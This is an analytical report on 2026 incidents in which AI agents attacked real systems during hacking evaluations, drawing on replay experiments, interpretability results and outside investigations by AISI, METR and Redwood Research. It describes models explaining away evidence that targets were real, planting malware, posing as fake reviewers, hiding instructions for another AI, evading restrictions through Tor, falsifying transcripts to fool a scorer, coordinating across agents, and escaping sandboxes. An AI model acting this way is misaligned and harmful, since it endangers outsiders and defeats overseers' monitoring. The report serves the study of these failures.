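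Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of those the researchers described as private notes. When it conceded some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of cases and withdrew the concession in 56%. At action 81, for instance, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that number a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most.

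Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believes. The model could also have no settled belief and give whatever answer suits the conversation. In that case, asking what would have changed its actions may be more useful than asking what it really believed.

### What stopped Mythos 5

In another set of replays, the researchers added a line to the command output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. After reading it, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

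This result partly favors Claude. If Mythos 5 had known all along that it was attacking real systems and had not cared, one more line confirming it should have made little difference. The line did change its behavior, so the model's beliefs about its surroundings affected what it did. But without an explicit statement, it treated the remaining doubt as permission to continue. A careful person would have waited until the doubt was resolved.

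Anthropic also found five places in the original transcript where Mythos 5 came across signs of the real internet and wrote that its next step would succeed whether the environment was real or simulated. None of the actions it was considering at those points was harmful, although the remarks sound indifferent.

In another experiment, a user message reminded Mythos 5 that only the hosts, services and accounts named in its task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. That rate fell to 55% when the model had worked for one turn after the reminder, and to 40% after three turns. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

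The momentum effect complicates Anthropic's view that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A rule in the opening prompt would have come more than 60 actions before Mythos 5 settled on PyPI. But it would also have been in place before the model began that course of action, unlike the reminders, which came afterward. The replays can't show which of these matters more.

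### The internal research model

The internal research model looked for evidence of whether it was on the real internet or in a simulation, then misread what it found. Separate instances judged that 66% of this evidence pointed to the real internet, but the model itself read only 31% that way. It read 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. When the researchers replayed this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

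The model was also fairly willing to admit fault. Researchers told it that it had accepted signs of a simulation while explaining away signs of reality, and asked if that was biased. Every answer conceded at least some bias, and 28% also concluded that the environment was real. The question was leading, so these concessions are weak evidence on their own. But when researchers asked Mythos 5 about bias in its own transcript, it admitted bias only about 23% of the time, which suggests a real difference between the two models.

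In July, Anthropic had credited this model for stopping after it recognized that a company was real. The researchers replayed the run from that point, for up to 10 actions each time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when they replaced the company's name with an invented one. When they added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying the company was real, it backed off every time.

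Recognizing the company therefore made a difference, but it rarely stopped the model within 10 actions. How serious this is depends on what the model would have done after that. If each stretch of 10 actions carried a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about even odds of stopping within 120 actions. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

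Giving the model a way to quit had a much larger effect. The researchers changed the instructions to let the model end the run with a command if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. It had to give a valid reason but could quit without penalty. When replays started at the point where the model discovered that its target had shut down, it quit within four turns in every replay. When they started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within 10 turns in 40% of replays.

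A permitted way to quit would therefore probably have prevented this incident, if the model had been told of it when the target disappeared. This is good evidence that the exercise's design contributed. But the model also had a strong tendency to keep pursuing the task. In another set of replays, the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. It left the real systems alone every time, but then always searched elsewhere for a simulated target.

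The researchers also asked Claude whether it would go ahead if it were certain its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it continued with the task anyway. It usually either argued that the target was simulated or narrowed its plans. Refusing to attack a real target and continuing with the task can be consistent if the model believes its current target is simulated.

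### Opus 4.7 and permission

When asked about its target, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that it was a real company and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. When the researchers gave it a choice of explanations, it assigned the highest probability, 47% on average, to the target being a real company that had made an arrangement with the exercise's organizers. It assigned 25% to the correct explanation, that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

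The model hardly examined this assumption. In replays of key moments, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorization only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers later asked who had authorized the attack and whether that covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it did not have permission. In one exchange, it acknowledged that it had probably deleted a real user's record and said it should have stopped when it realized the system was real.

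The replays confirmed that authorization mattered more than realism. Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays. The figure was about 67% when the researchers added a registration record for the company's web address showing that the business was years old. It fell to about 23%, mostly reading pages or user data, when they added a banner to the company's system saying that access was not permitted. Scanning, changing data and attempts to get past a login fell from about 21% to 2%. A more forceful note from the user prohibiting access stopped this behavior completely.

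These results make Opus 4.7 look better than Mythos 5, because Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed it had permission and mostly held back when something contradicted that assumption. But it shouldn't have needed a banner to know that a real company's user accounts were off limits. It already knew the accounts belonged to real people, and it saw the problem when asked a single direct question.

Anthropic did not resample the January incident. When asked what it was attacking, the early version of Opus 4.6 always answered that the machines were built for the exercise or belonged to a participant, and it always said it had authorization. It seems to have made much the same mistake about permission as Opus 4.7, although nobody has tested whether a warning would have stopped it.

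### What the interpretability tools found

The researchers also used two tools to check the models' internal activity for signs of beliefs that did not appear in their writing. The first, a natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity at a given point into a written description, which sometimes contains fabricated details. The second, which Anthropic calls the template lens, measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word.

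Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. For example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the autoencoder described a real Stripe page. The template lens found activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparison text.

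The researchers also looked for signs that the models were inventing excuses. They found a stable signal of this in 103 (about 4%) of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For the internal research model, they found it in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would spare a real target but then carried on. They did not reliably find it in answers where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped.

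Anthropic rightly treats this as weak evidence. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just accurately describe a paragraph in which the model argues that it can continue. The 19% is hard to judge because Anthropic does not say how often the same signal appears when a model is not discussing simulation. Because a real Stripe page looks real, the tool may have detected the page's appearance rather than a hidden belief.

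### Newer models and simulated replications

To find out whether other models behave the same way, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. An AI model acting as an automated auditor constructed the environment and tried to bring out bad behavior. The hacking exercise could not be solved within its stated scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a backdoored package, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. They also gave models ordinary coding tasks that could not be completed without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

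| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did far worse in the hacking exercise than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worse than all its other production models across all the replications, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 attempting more sandbox escapes. The coding tasks also cast some doubt on Anthropic's belief that Claude is unlikely to act as it did in these incidents in ordinary use, where nobody has told it to attack anything. But those tasks were designed to be impossible within the rules, and most users do not set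 tasks like that.

In every run in which a model did severe harm, it had written that at least part of the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Mythos 5 was right that no real people were involved, because the whole experiment was simulated. The result shows how readily it causes harm when it believes this, but can't show whether it would believe this when real people were involved.

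The researchers also gave other models the original transcripts, cut off just before a harmful step, and observed their next turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in 100%. But on the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always went ahead against the neighboring machines.

In another replication, Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, with easy exploits, a task that no model could complete honestly, and notes from other agents explaining how to attack. None of its production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs. The results support OpenAI's view that rewarding cheating in training contributed to its incident, and are some evidence that the released Claude models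 differ from the OpenAI models involved. However, Anthropic told the models that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count as solving the task, which gave them less reason to try. The copy also did not include weeks of interaction between agents.

To look for a cause, the researchers scored models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4, which was better than the older models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 (4.5 to 5.9) but worse than the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 (both below 2). On this test, then, Mythos 5 was not the outlier that Anthropic describes elsewhere in the report.

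Anthropic then took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and trained it on more of the tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries. Its average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, whereas the released Mythos 5 reached 4.1. This is the best evidence that training can reduce the problem, because both models started from the same point.

### A British test of the same model

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) used similar methods to study a different incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software project during AISI's July tests. The researchers edited the summary Mythos 5 had of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications, such as that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated replies to its commands, or asked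 it about the attack.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead of answering, it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays. Anthropic had found that one explicit line about the real internet always stopped the original upload. Replay length may partly explain the difference, since Anthropic's replays were short and the British ones ran for up to 50 turns, which gave the model more time to drift from what it had read.

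Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the developer was simulated. It often inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. As Järviniemi and colleagues note, a human who uses Claude to write code would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments they found were for the developer being simulated. Because the developer was real, bad arguments were more likely to support this false conclusion, but Mythos 5 also used more of them than any other model tested.

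The institute then ran 100 simulated scenarios that specified which target was in scope. Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, which makes its figure hard to interpret.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in only 1% and 0.3% of runs, compared with rates of severe harm above 30% in Anthropic's hacking exercise. The two tests measured different things, and Anthropic's auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how these models would behave in a real test. Mythos 5 was the worst in both.

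XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Britain's AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they were more aware of being in a test. AISI says it can't confidently credit training. In its scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while later Anthropic models did so much more often. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it would behave otherwise.

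In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, in which awareness of being tested appeared to affect Opus 5's behavior in 32% of its behavioral audits and Mythos 5.1's in 35%. For a later model, Mythos 5.2, cheema argues that Anthropic reports how often this happens but gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behavior.

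### From these results to misalignment

Each replay starts partway through a run and keeps the choices made before that point. By action 67, Mythos 5 had already reached the internet and was considering public services it could use, and Anthropic acknowledges that some misconduct in the replays may be a continuation of earlier misconduct. The replays are therefore better evidence of what makes a model stop than of how often it would misbehave in the first place. The hundreds of replays of the PyPI run also all come from one run, so they can't show whether that run was typical. The replications help because they start from scratch, and Mythos 5 did badly in those too.

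The simulated replies are a problem for both methods because a model has good reason to think its environment is fake if they look artificial. This does not seem to have affected the British replays of Mythos 5 much, since the model considered whether the results of its commands were simulated in only 9% of those replays. Anthropic does not give an equivalent figure for its own replays.

A language model that grades too strictly or too leniently will do so for edited and unedited transcripts alike, so the measured effects of the scope reminder and the authorization banner are fairly reliable. The absolute rates are less reliable. At action 67, for example, Mythos 5 acted outside the test environment in about 45% of the replays that tested signs of realism, but in the comparison between models it went ahead in about 77%. These figures do not contradict each other, because the two experiments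 ran for different lengths and counted different things, but neither is simply the chance that Mythos 5 would attack.

Claude's conduct can be called misaligned even if Claude sincerely believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic wants its models to respect boundaries and avoid harming outsiders, and a model that carelessly decides a security company's database is simulated does not meet that standard. The evidence for carelessness is strong. Mythos 5 often noticed that its target might be real and went ahead, and Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real and did not ask who had authorized the attack. The evidence that either model knowingly deceived anyone is much weaker, and Anthropic does not claim that they did. Even sincere mistakes can defeat oversight, because biased reasoning can, as Anthropic found, mislead monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

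Outsiders can verify what Mythos 5 wrote and did from the released PyPI transcript, but they would need access to the model without its cyber safeguards to repeat the replays. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published an analysis of the transcript yet.

Anthropic was studying its own models, so its favorable conclusions need more outside support than its unfavorable ones. The British experiments support the unfavorable finding that Mythos 5 explains away evidence of harm, but not Anthropic's more reassuring suggestion that its newer models improved because of better training.

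## Reports by outside investigators: the UK AI Security Institute and METR

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated an incident in its own July test, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, so it had its own records to work from. METR has published an investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

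### What the agents did in the British test

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, to compare an existing range with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted beyond the scope of the test 19 times, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

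A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in pursuit of one plan. It searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for words related to its exercise, and chose a real project that it apparently mistook for part of the task. It then proposed a code change containing malware. To get the change approved, it set up a second account that posed as an independent reviewer, and it emailed the project's two maintainers under invented identities. It also hid instructions in a bug report for somebody's AI coding assistant to follow. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram of the attack from AISI's technical report, with a timeline covering 34.5 hours.

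The plan failed because people were suspicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer about the malware. In response, the agent used its second account to try to discredit Demir. The Record reported that the agent also rewrote its code history to remove the evidence and claimed that the malicious part was an accident. In its reasoning, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting a fake endorsement so that it would look independent.

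AISI has found no real-world harm from these incidents, but it wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In one case, someone who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

Mythos 5 also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol likewise used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public view, to find out whether a machine in the exercise was checking GitHub for updates. As part of the same action, it tried to get around account and request limits and registered with outside network services. In its other unsanctioned action, it tried to make a server holding attack code reachable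 from the public internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

In September, Anthropic described its four incidents as limited in kind, partly because they involved no coordination or concealment. Its report did not cover the British test, in which Mythos 5 engaged in both. Anthropic's description may be accurate for the four incidents, but it can't be generalized to Mythos 5's behavior as a whole.

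### How AISI stopped it, and what it blames

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the agent's activity, and they found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

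AISI discovered the incident quickly compared with the AI companies, which took weeks or months to discover most of theirs. But the agents' misconduct had started on 25 July, and nobody had set up monitoring of the evaluation itself. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's network. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day, after notifying GitHub.

AISI accepts much of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. Willison was surprised that the agents had such open access, but he was not surprised that they attacked real targets, given that the classifiers were off.

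The instructions were also poor. The prompt listed targets but gave no rules for the open internet, which AISI had not thought clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go out of scope to solve the challenge. Tasks that seemed impossible were a factor at Hugging Face too. But AISI found that in other runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

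### A Claude model with an intended connection

Anthropic's July defense of Claude was that the internet connection was accidental and the prompt falsely ruled out internet access. Neither circumstance applies here, yet Mythos 5 targeted outsiders and still described the people it was deceiving as simulated. The false statement in Irregular's prompts may have encouraged that belief, but Mythos 5 evidently formed it without such a statement.

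The case also tests, imperfectly, Anthropic's view that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. AISI had set no rules for the internet and had provided the connection for downloading tools, so an agent could reasonably have concluded that it was free to visit GitHub. But inventing people to pressure a software maintainer is much harder to explain as a misunderstanding about permission to download.

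Every run had a working internet connection, so AISI's figures also show the rate of misconduct among agents that could reach the internet, which Anthropic's figure of one break-in per 23,500 runs can't. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and about 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates come from one difficult evaluation with errors in some of its prompts, and the runs influenced one another, because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behavior is elsewhere.

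Still, this is the only known case in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same real test with internet access deliberately enabled, and Anthropic's model behaved worse. That counts against the view that OpenAI's problem is unruly models while the other companies' is faulty equipment. It does not clear OpenAI, whose internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face and does not appear to have taken part in the British test.

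In October, Anthropic published its own assessment of the British incident. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the company considered the model's behavior severe. AISI's follow-up study suggests that the behavior could have been more common if the attacks had been easier. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5 held back in simulated scenarios, its main reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more often held back because they judged the attack harmful or out of scope.

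### METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents

By the time Anthropic published its September report, it had signed an agreement with METR. METR can see transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, which should help it judge whether the incidents were isolated. Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

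METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation by early December. Eight weeks from the September report would have been early November, so METR may have extended the work or may still be writing it up. The investigation's main known effect so far is that preparing for it led Anthropic to discover the January break-in.

METR's other published work on Anthropic does not settle what happened in the four incidents. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's internal assessment of the dangers its models pose. The reviewers' only source was the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

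METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much better access for this study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. If similar terms apply to the incident investigation, readers may learn METR's conclusions without seeing the main evidence for them.

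### What investigators found at OpenAI

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They took no payment from OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the package server as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents acted as coordinators. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents to run experiments that could ruin their own chances of completing their tasks.

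OpenAI had written in July that its models went to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that many of the agents were more interested in making their cheating look legitimate than in stealing answers. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed, wrongly, that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the intended software flaw. They hoped that records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how the scorer worked.

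The agents had also learned to falsify their own transcripts by making them show one command while they ran another. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These examples were small, obvious tests of a way to fool the scorer, but the investigators could not rule out subtler changes that they had missed, which matters because nearly every account of the 2026 incidents relies on transcripts.

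The blogger thezvi read both reports and wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's mostly confirmed what people already knew and that METR's was far more alarming. They differ partly because OpenAI's report covered security failures and remedies, while METR's concentrated on the agents' reasoning and cooperation.

The team's independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates the team could study, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information, and it removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could not run that model.

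They also depended on OpenAI for their data. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and the report changed substantially each time. By the last visit, which METR dates to 15 and 16 August, OpenAI had supplied a much broader set. To check the final set, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

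No team could read that much material in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do much of the analysis. This used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues caught the model making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

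### Which cases nobody outside has reviewed

| Incident | Outside investigation | Findings published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research | Yes, on the agents' conduct from 26 June to 13 July |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Australian government | No technical findings known |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta: Irregular tests | None known | None |
| Anthropic: four incidents in Irregular tests | METR | None known |
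| Anthropic and OpenAI: British test | AISI, with a METR review planned | Yes, from AISI in August and October; none known from METR |

For the Google and Meta cases, and the OpenAI case involving Irregular, the public has only the companies' statements and what Irregular has told reporters. Irregular has been conducting its own investigation, but it built the test environment, and the AI companies are its customers.

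OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also names the security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI engaged to help validate its main findings. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it is a weaker check than a separate report because OpenAI decides what the public learns of CrowdStrike's conclusions.

In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misconduct. They found several new weaknesses.

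### What outsiders can establish

AISI's evidence is useful partly because AISI does not sell models. AISI reported that its own test went wrong, and GitHub has confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. This makes it hard to argue that the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools, as some commentators wondered, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

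AISI isn't neutral, however. It designed the test, so it had a reason to stress the model's conduct, just as Anthropic had a reason to stress the test's faults. Even so, AISI admitted to weak monitoring and errors in its prompts, and Anthropic accepted that its model had behaved badly. They also shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement isn't entirely independent. A few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, so both at least had the same evidence.

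Outside investigators have the most difficulty establishing causes. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that rewarding the model for finishing tasks during training contributed to Mythos 5's conduct, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained it. Anthropic could compare two versions of Mythos 5 with different training, which no outside investigator could have done without the company's help. A company can also search hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents nobody else knows about, whereas an outside team usually starts from incidents it hears about.

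An outside team is better placed to ask questions that a company would rather avoid, if the company allows it. In July, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and open the most serious to deeper investigation, The Decoder reported. The OpenAI investigation answered many of METR's questions about what the agents did and why, but did not cover its questions about training or about worse behavior in other settings. Anthropic's agreement seems to give METR more time and access, but its value depends on what METR can publish.

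People with no special access have checked one detail. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) describes an online group that looks for traces of AI agents on the open web. Apparently in early August, about a month before Anthropic released the transcript, a member called Boyd correctly identified "mlflow-ui" as the malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded to PyPI. This kind of checking works when an agent leaves something in public, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI and GitHub. It is much less useful for Gemini's break-ins, which took place inside the systems of companies that Google has not named.

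## The dispute over blame: faulty test setup or faulty model conduct

Anthropic distinguished its incidents from OpenAI's on the day it disclosed them, before it had run its experiments on Claude and before METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its July report listed four differences: Anthropic had found the incidents itself, Claude had used an open path to the internet, the failure was mainly operational, and the newest model had stopped.

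Only half of that list concerns how Claude behaved. Searching old records reflects well on a company, and an open path explains how a model got online, but neither is evidence about what the model did next. Anthropic has since weakened both claims about Claude's behavior.

Google defended its model more firmly than Anthropic had. Anthropic conceded in July that Mythos 5's efforts to publish its package fell short of ideal behavior, but Google's Heather Adkins said that Gemini had acted appropriately. *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May* (McKay, 2026) also quotes her as saying that the events highlight the importance of training powerful models to act responsibly. Adkins may have meant that Gemini's training had worked, but she would have had little reason to mention training if the test setup were the whole explanation.

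Some reporters made the same distinction between an open path and an exploited flaw. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* did so, although it also called Claude's incidents "breakouts". In September, Kerns attributed Google's case to human error. Irregular had given that explanation itself, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

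The Medicare announcement could have sharpened the contrast, since an error at Irregular can't explain that breach. But four days later, the security-testing firm Netragard extended the setup explanation to OpenAI in *OpenAI’s Australian Medicare Breach* (2026). Netragard argued that the agent had not gone rogue, and blamed weak security at the victim and a "sloppy harness" at OpenAI. Mills, writing for Axios, described the biggest AI companies as facing a similar challenge. At the Australian hearing in October, Anthropic's Dave Orr set his company apart on other grounds.

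### The argument for blaming the setup

Constantin (2026) makes the argument most fully in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Constantin attributes the incidents to one badly configured test environment and so treats them as a problem of managing a supplier. They would be about what models can do, Constantin writes, if four companies had independently lost control of four models. Constantin calls the Irregular cases "a sandbox failure rather than an escape", because a model that attacks aggressively inside what it takes to be an exercise is doing the task it was given.

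An AI agent should not guess passwords during ordinary office work, but doing so is part of its job in a capture-the-flag exercise. According to Claude's prompt, there was no internet access, which implied that every machine it could reach belonged to the exercise. Anthropic argued in July that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation. On this view, the people who wrote the prompt caused Claude to make a mistake of fact.

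A blocked connection, unlike an open one, is evidence that somebody does not want traffic to leave the network. OpenAI's agents met such a block on 9 July and found a way around it. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents also turned other software into message boards in two incidents, at Hugging Face and on the German wiki, to share ways of cheating on tests. None of the four companies has reported anything like that from Irregular's exercises.

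The case for blaming the models is weaker in a hacking test, because an agent told to break into things might take a blocked connection for another obstacle that the testers wanted it to beat. But this reading is unlikely for OpenAI's agents, because METR and Redwood Research found that many of them were trying to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer. Those agents had some idea that they weren't doing what the testers wanted.

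The argument also depends on the model having sincerely believed what the prompt implied. Opus 4.7 did not, because it recognized its target as a real company. At most, it mistakenly believed that the company had given permission.

### Why the models went on attacking

McKay accepts that human error now looks like the root cause of the Irregular incidents, but says the models still acted in unpredictable and dangerous ways once they were online. An open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it continued after recognizing that the company was real.

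Anthropic accepted much of this objection in September, writing that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." By that standard, a misconfigured network doesn't excuse a model's bad behavior. Anthropic still maintains that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle who or what was to blame, because a model that had stopped at the first sign that its target was a real company would also have done little harm on the same open network.

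The British test is even harder to blame on a faulty setup, because AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose and Mythos 5 attacked outsiders anyway.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes a position between the two sides. McKerchar treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as the same containment problem, in which familiar security practices still decide the outcome. But McKerchar also warns that authorizing a model to attack one target does not limit where it goes, so an agent that a company uses to test its own systems may attack its suppliers. McKerchar therefore counts a model's alignment as part of operational security and a backup to fixed controls. This is sensible for someone defending a network, who can't know in advance which safeguard will fail.

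Jack Cable, chief executive of the AI security startup Corridor, objected to how Google handled its case. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the owner privately and allow time to fix it before publishing, so that criminals can't use the flaw in the meantime. Cable said it felt as if Google was trying to "hide behind the norms" of this practice when the case was "a very different problem", as McKay reports from the *Wall Street Journal*. His objection seems right. Keeping quiet about a company's weak password protects the company, but Google could have disclosed that Gemini had broken into three systems without naming them.

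### Whether the same excuse covers OpenAI

People were blaming the setup for OpenAI's conduct before Anthropic had disclosed anything. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) collected comments from Australian academics on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, wrote that the agent had pursued its assigned task too far and that the real concern was inadequate safeguards. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales thought talk of an escape was alarmist, and wrote that the agent had done what it was asked to do, in a nefarious way. Anthropic later made similar arguments for Claude.

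Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland who chairs Effective Altruism Australia, disagreed. He wrote that the model had failed a test of alignment, and that stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring would treat only the symptom: "Thicker walls do not contain a model determined to get out." He believed that OpenAI had caught the model because it made no effort to hide, and expected smarter models to learn to hide what they had done. A month later, METR and Redwood Research reported that some of the agents had already been falsifying their transcripts.

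The companies' staff are divided too. Mills reported that some people at OpenAI see the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, caused partly by unusual testing of an unreleased model. Security researchers told Axios that simple fixes would prevent parts of it. Other AI executives and safety researchers had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behavior, because the newest models are so persistent that developers would have to anticipate every route they might take. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, though those tasks could not be solved any other way.

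Netragard's version of the argument is less persuasive for Medicare than for Irregular's tests, because the Medicare agent's assignment was research and not hacking.

### The developer's responsibility for both

Several commentators consider the distinction between setup and conduct less important because they hold the developer responsible for both. Nishan Mills, who lectures in AI at La Trobe University, wrote in the Scimex collection that "the AI went rogue" must not become a way to shift responsibility from the institutions behind the model. Jacqueline Boaks, an ethicist at Curtin University, argued that responsibility must rest with a human. Vanessa Teague, a cybersecurity researcher, noted that OpenAI's first post contained no apology or offer to pay for damage.

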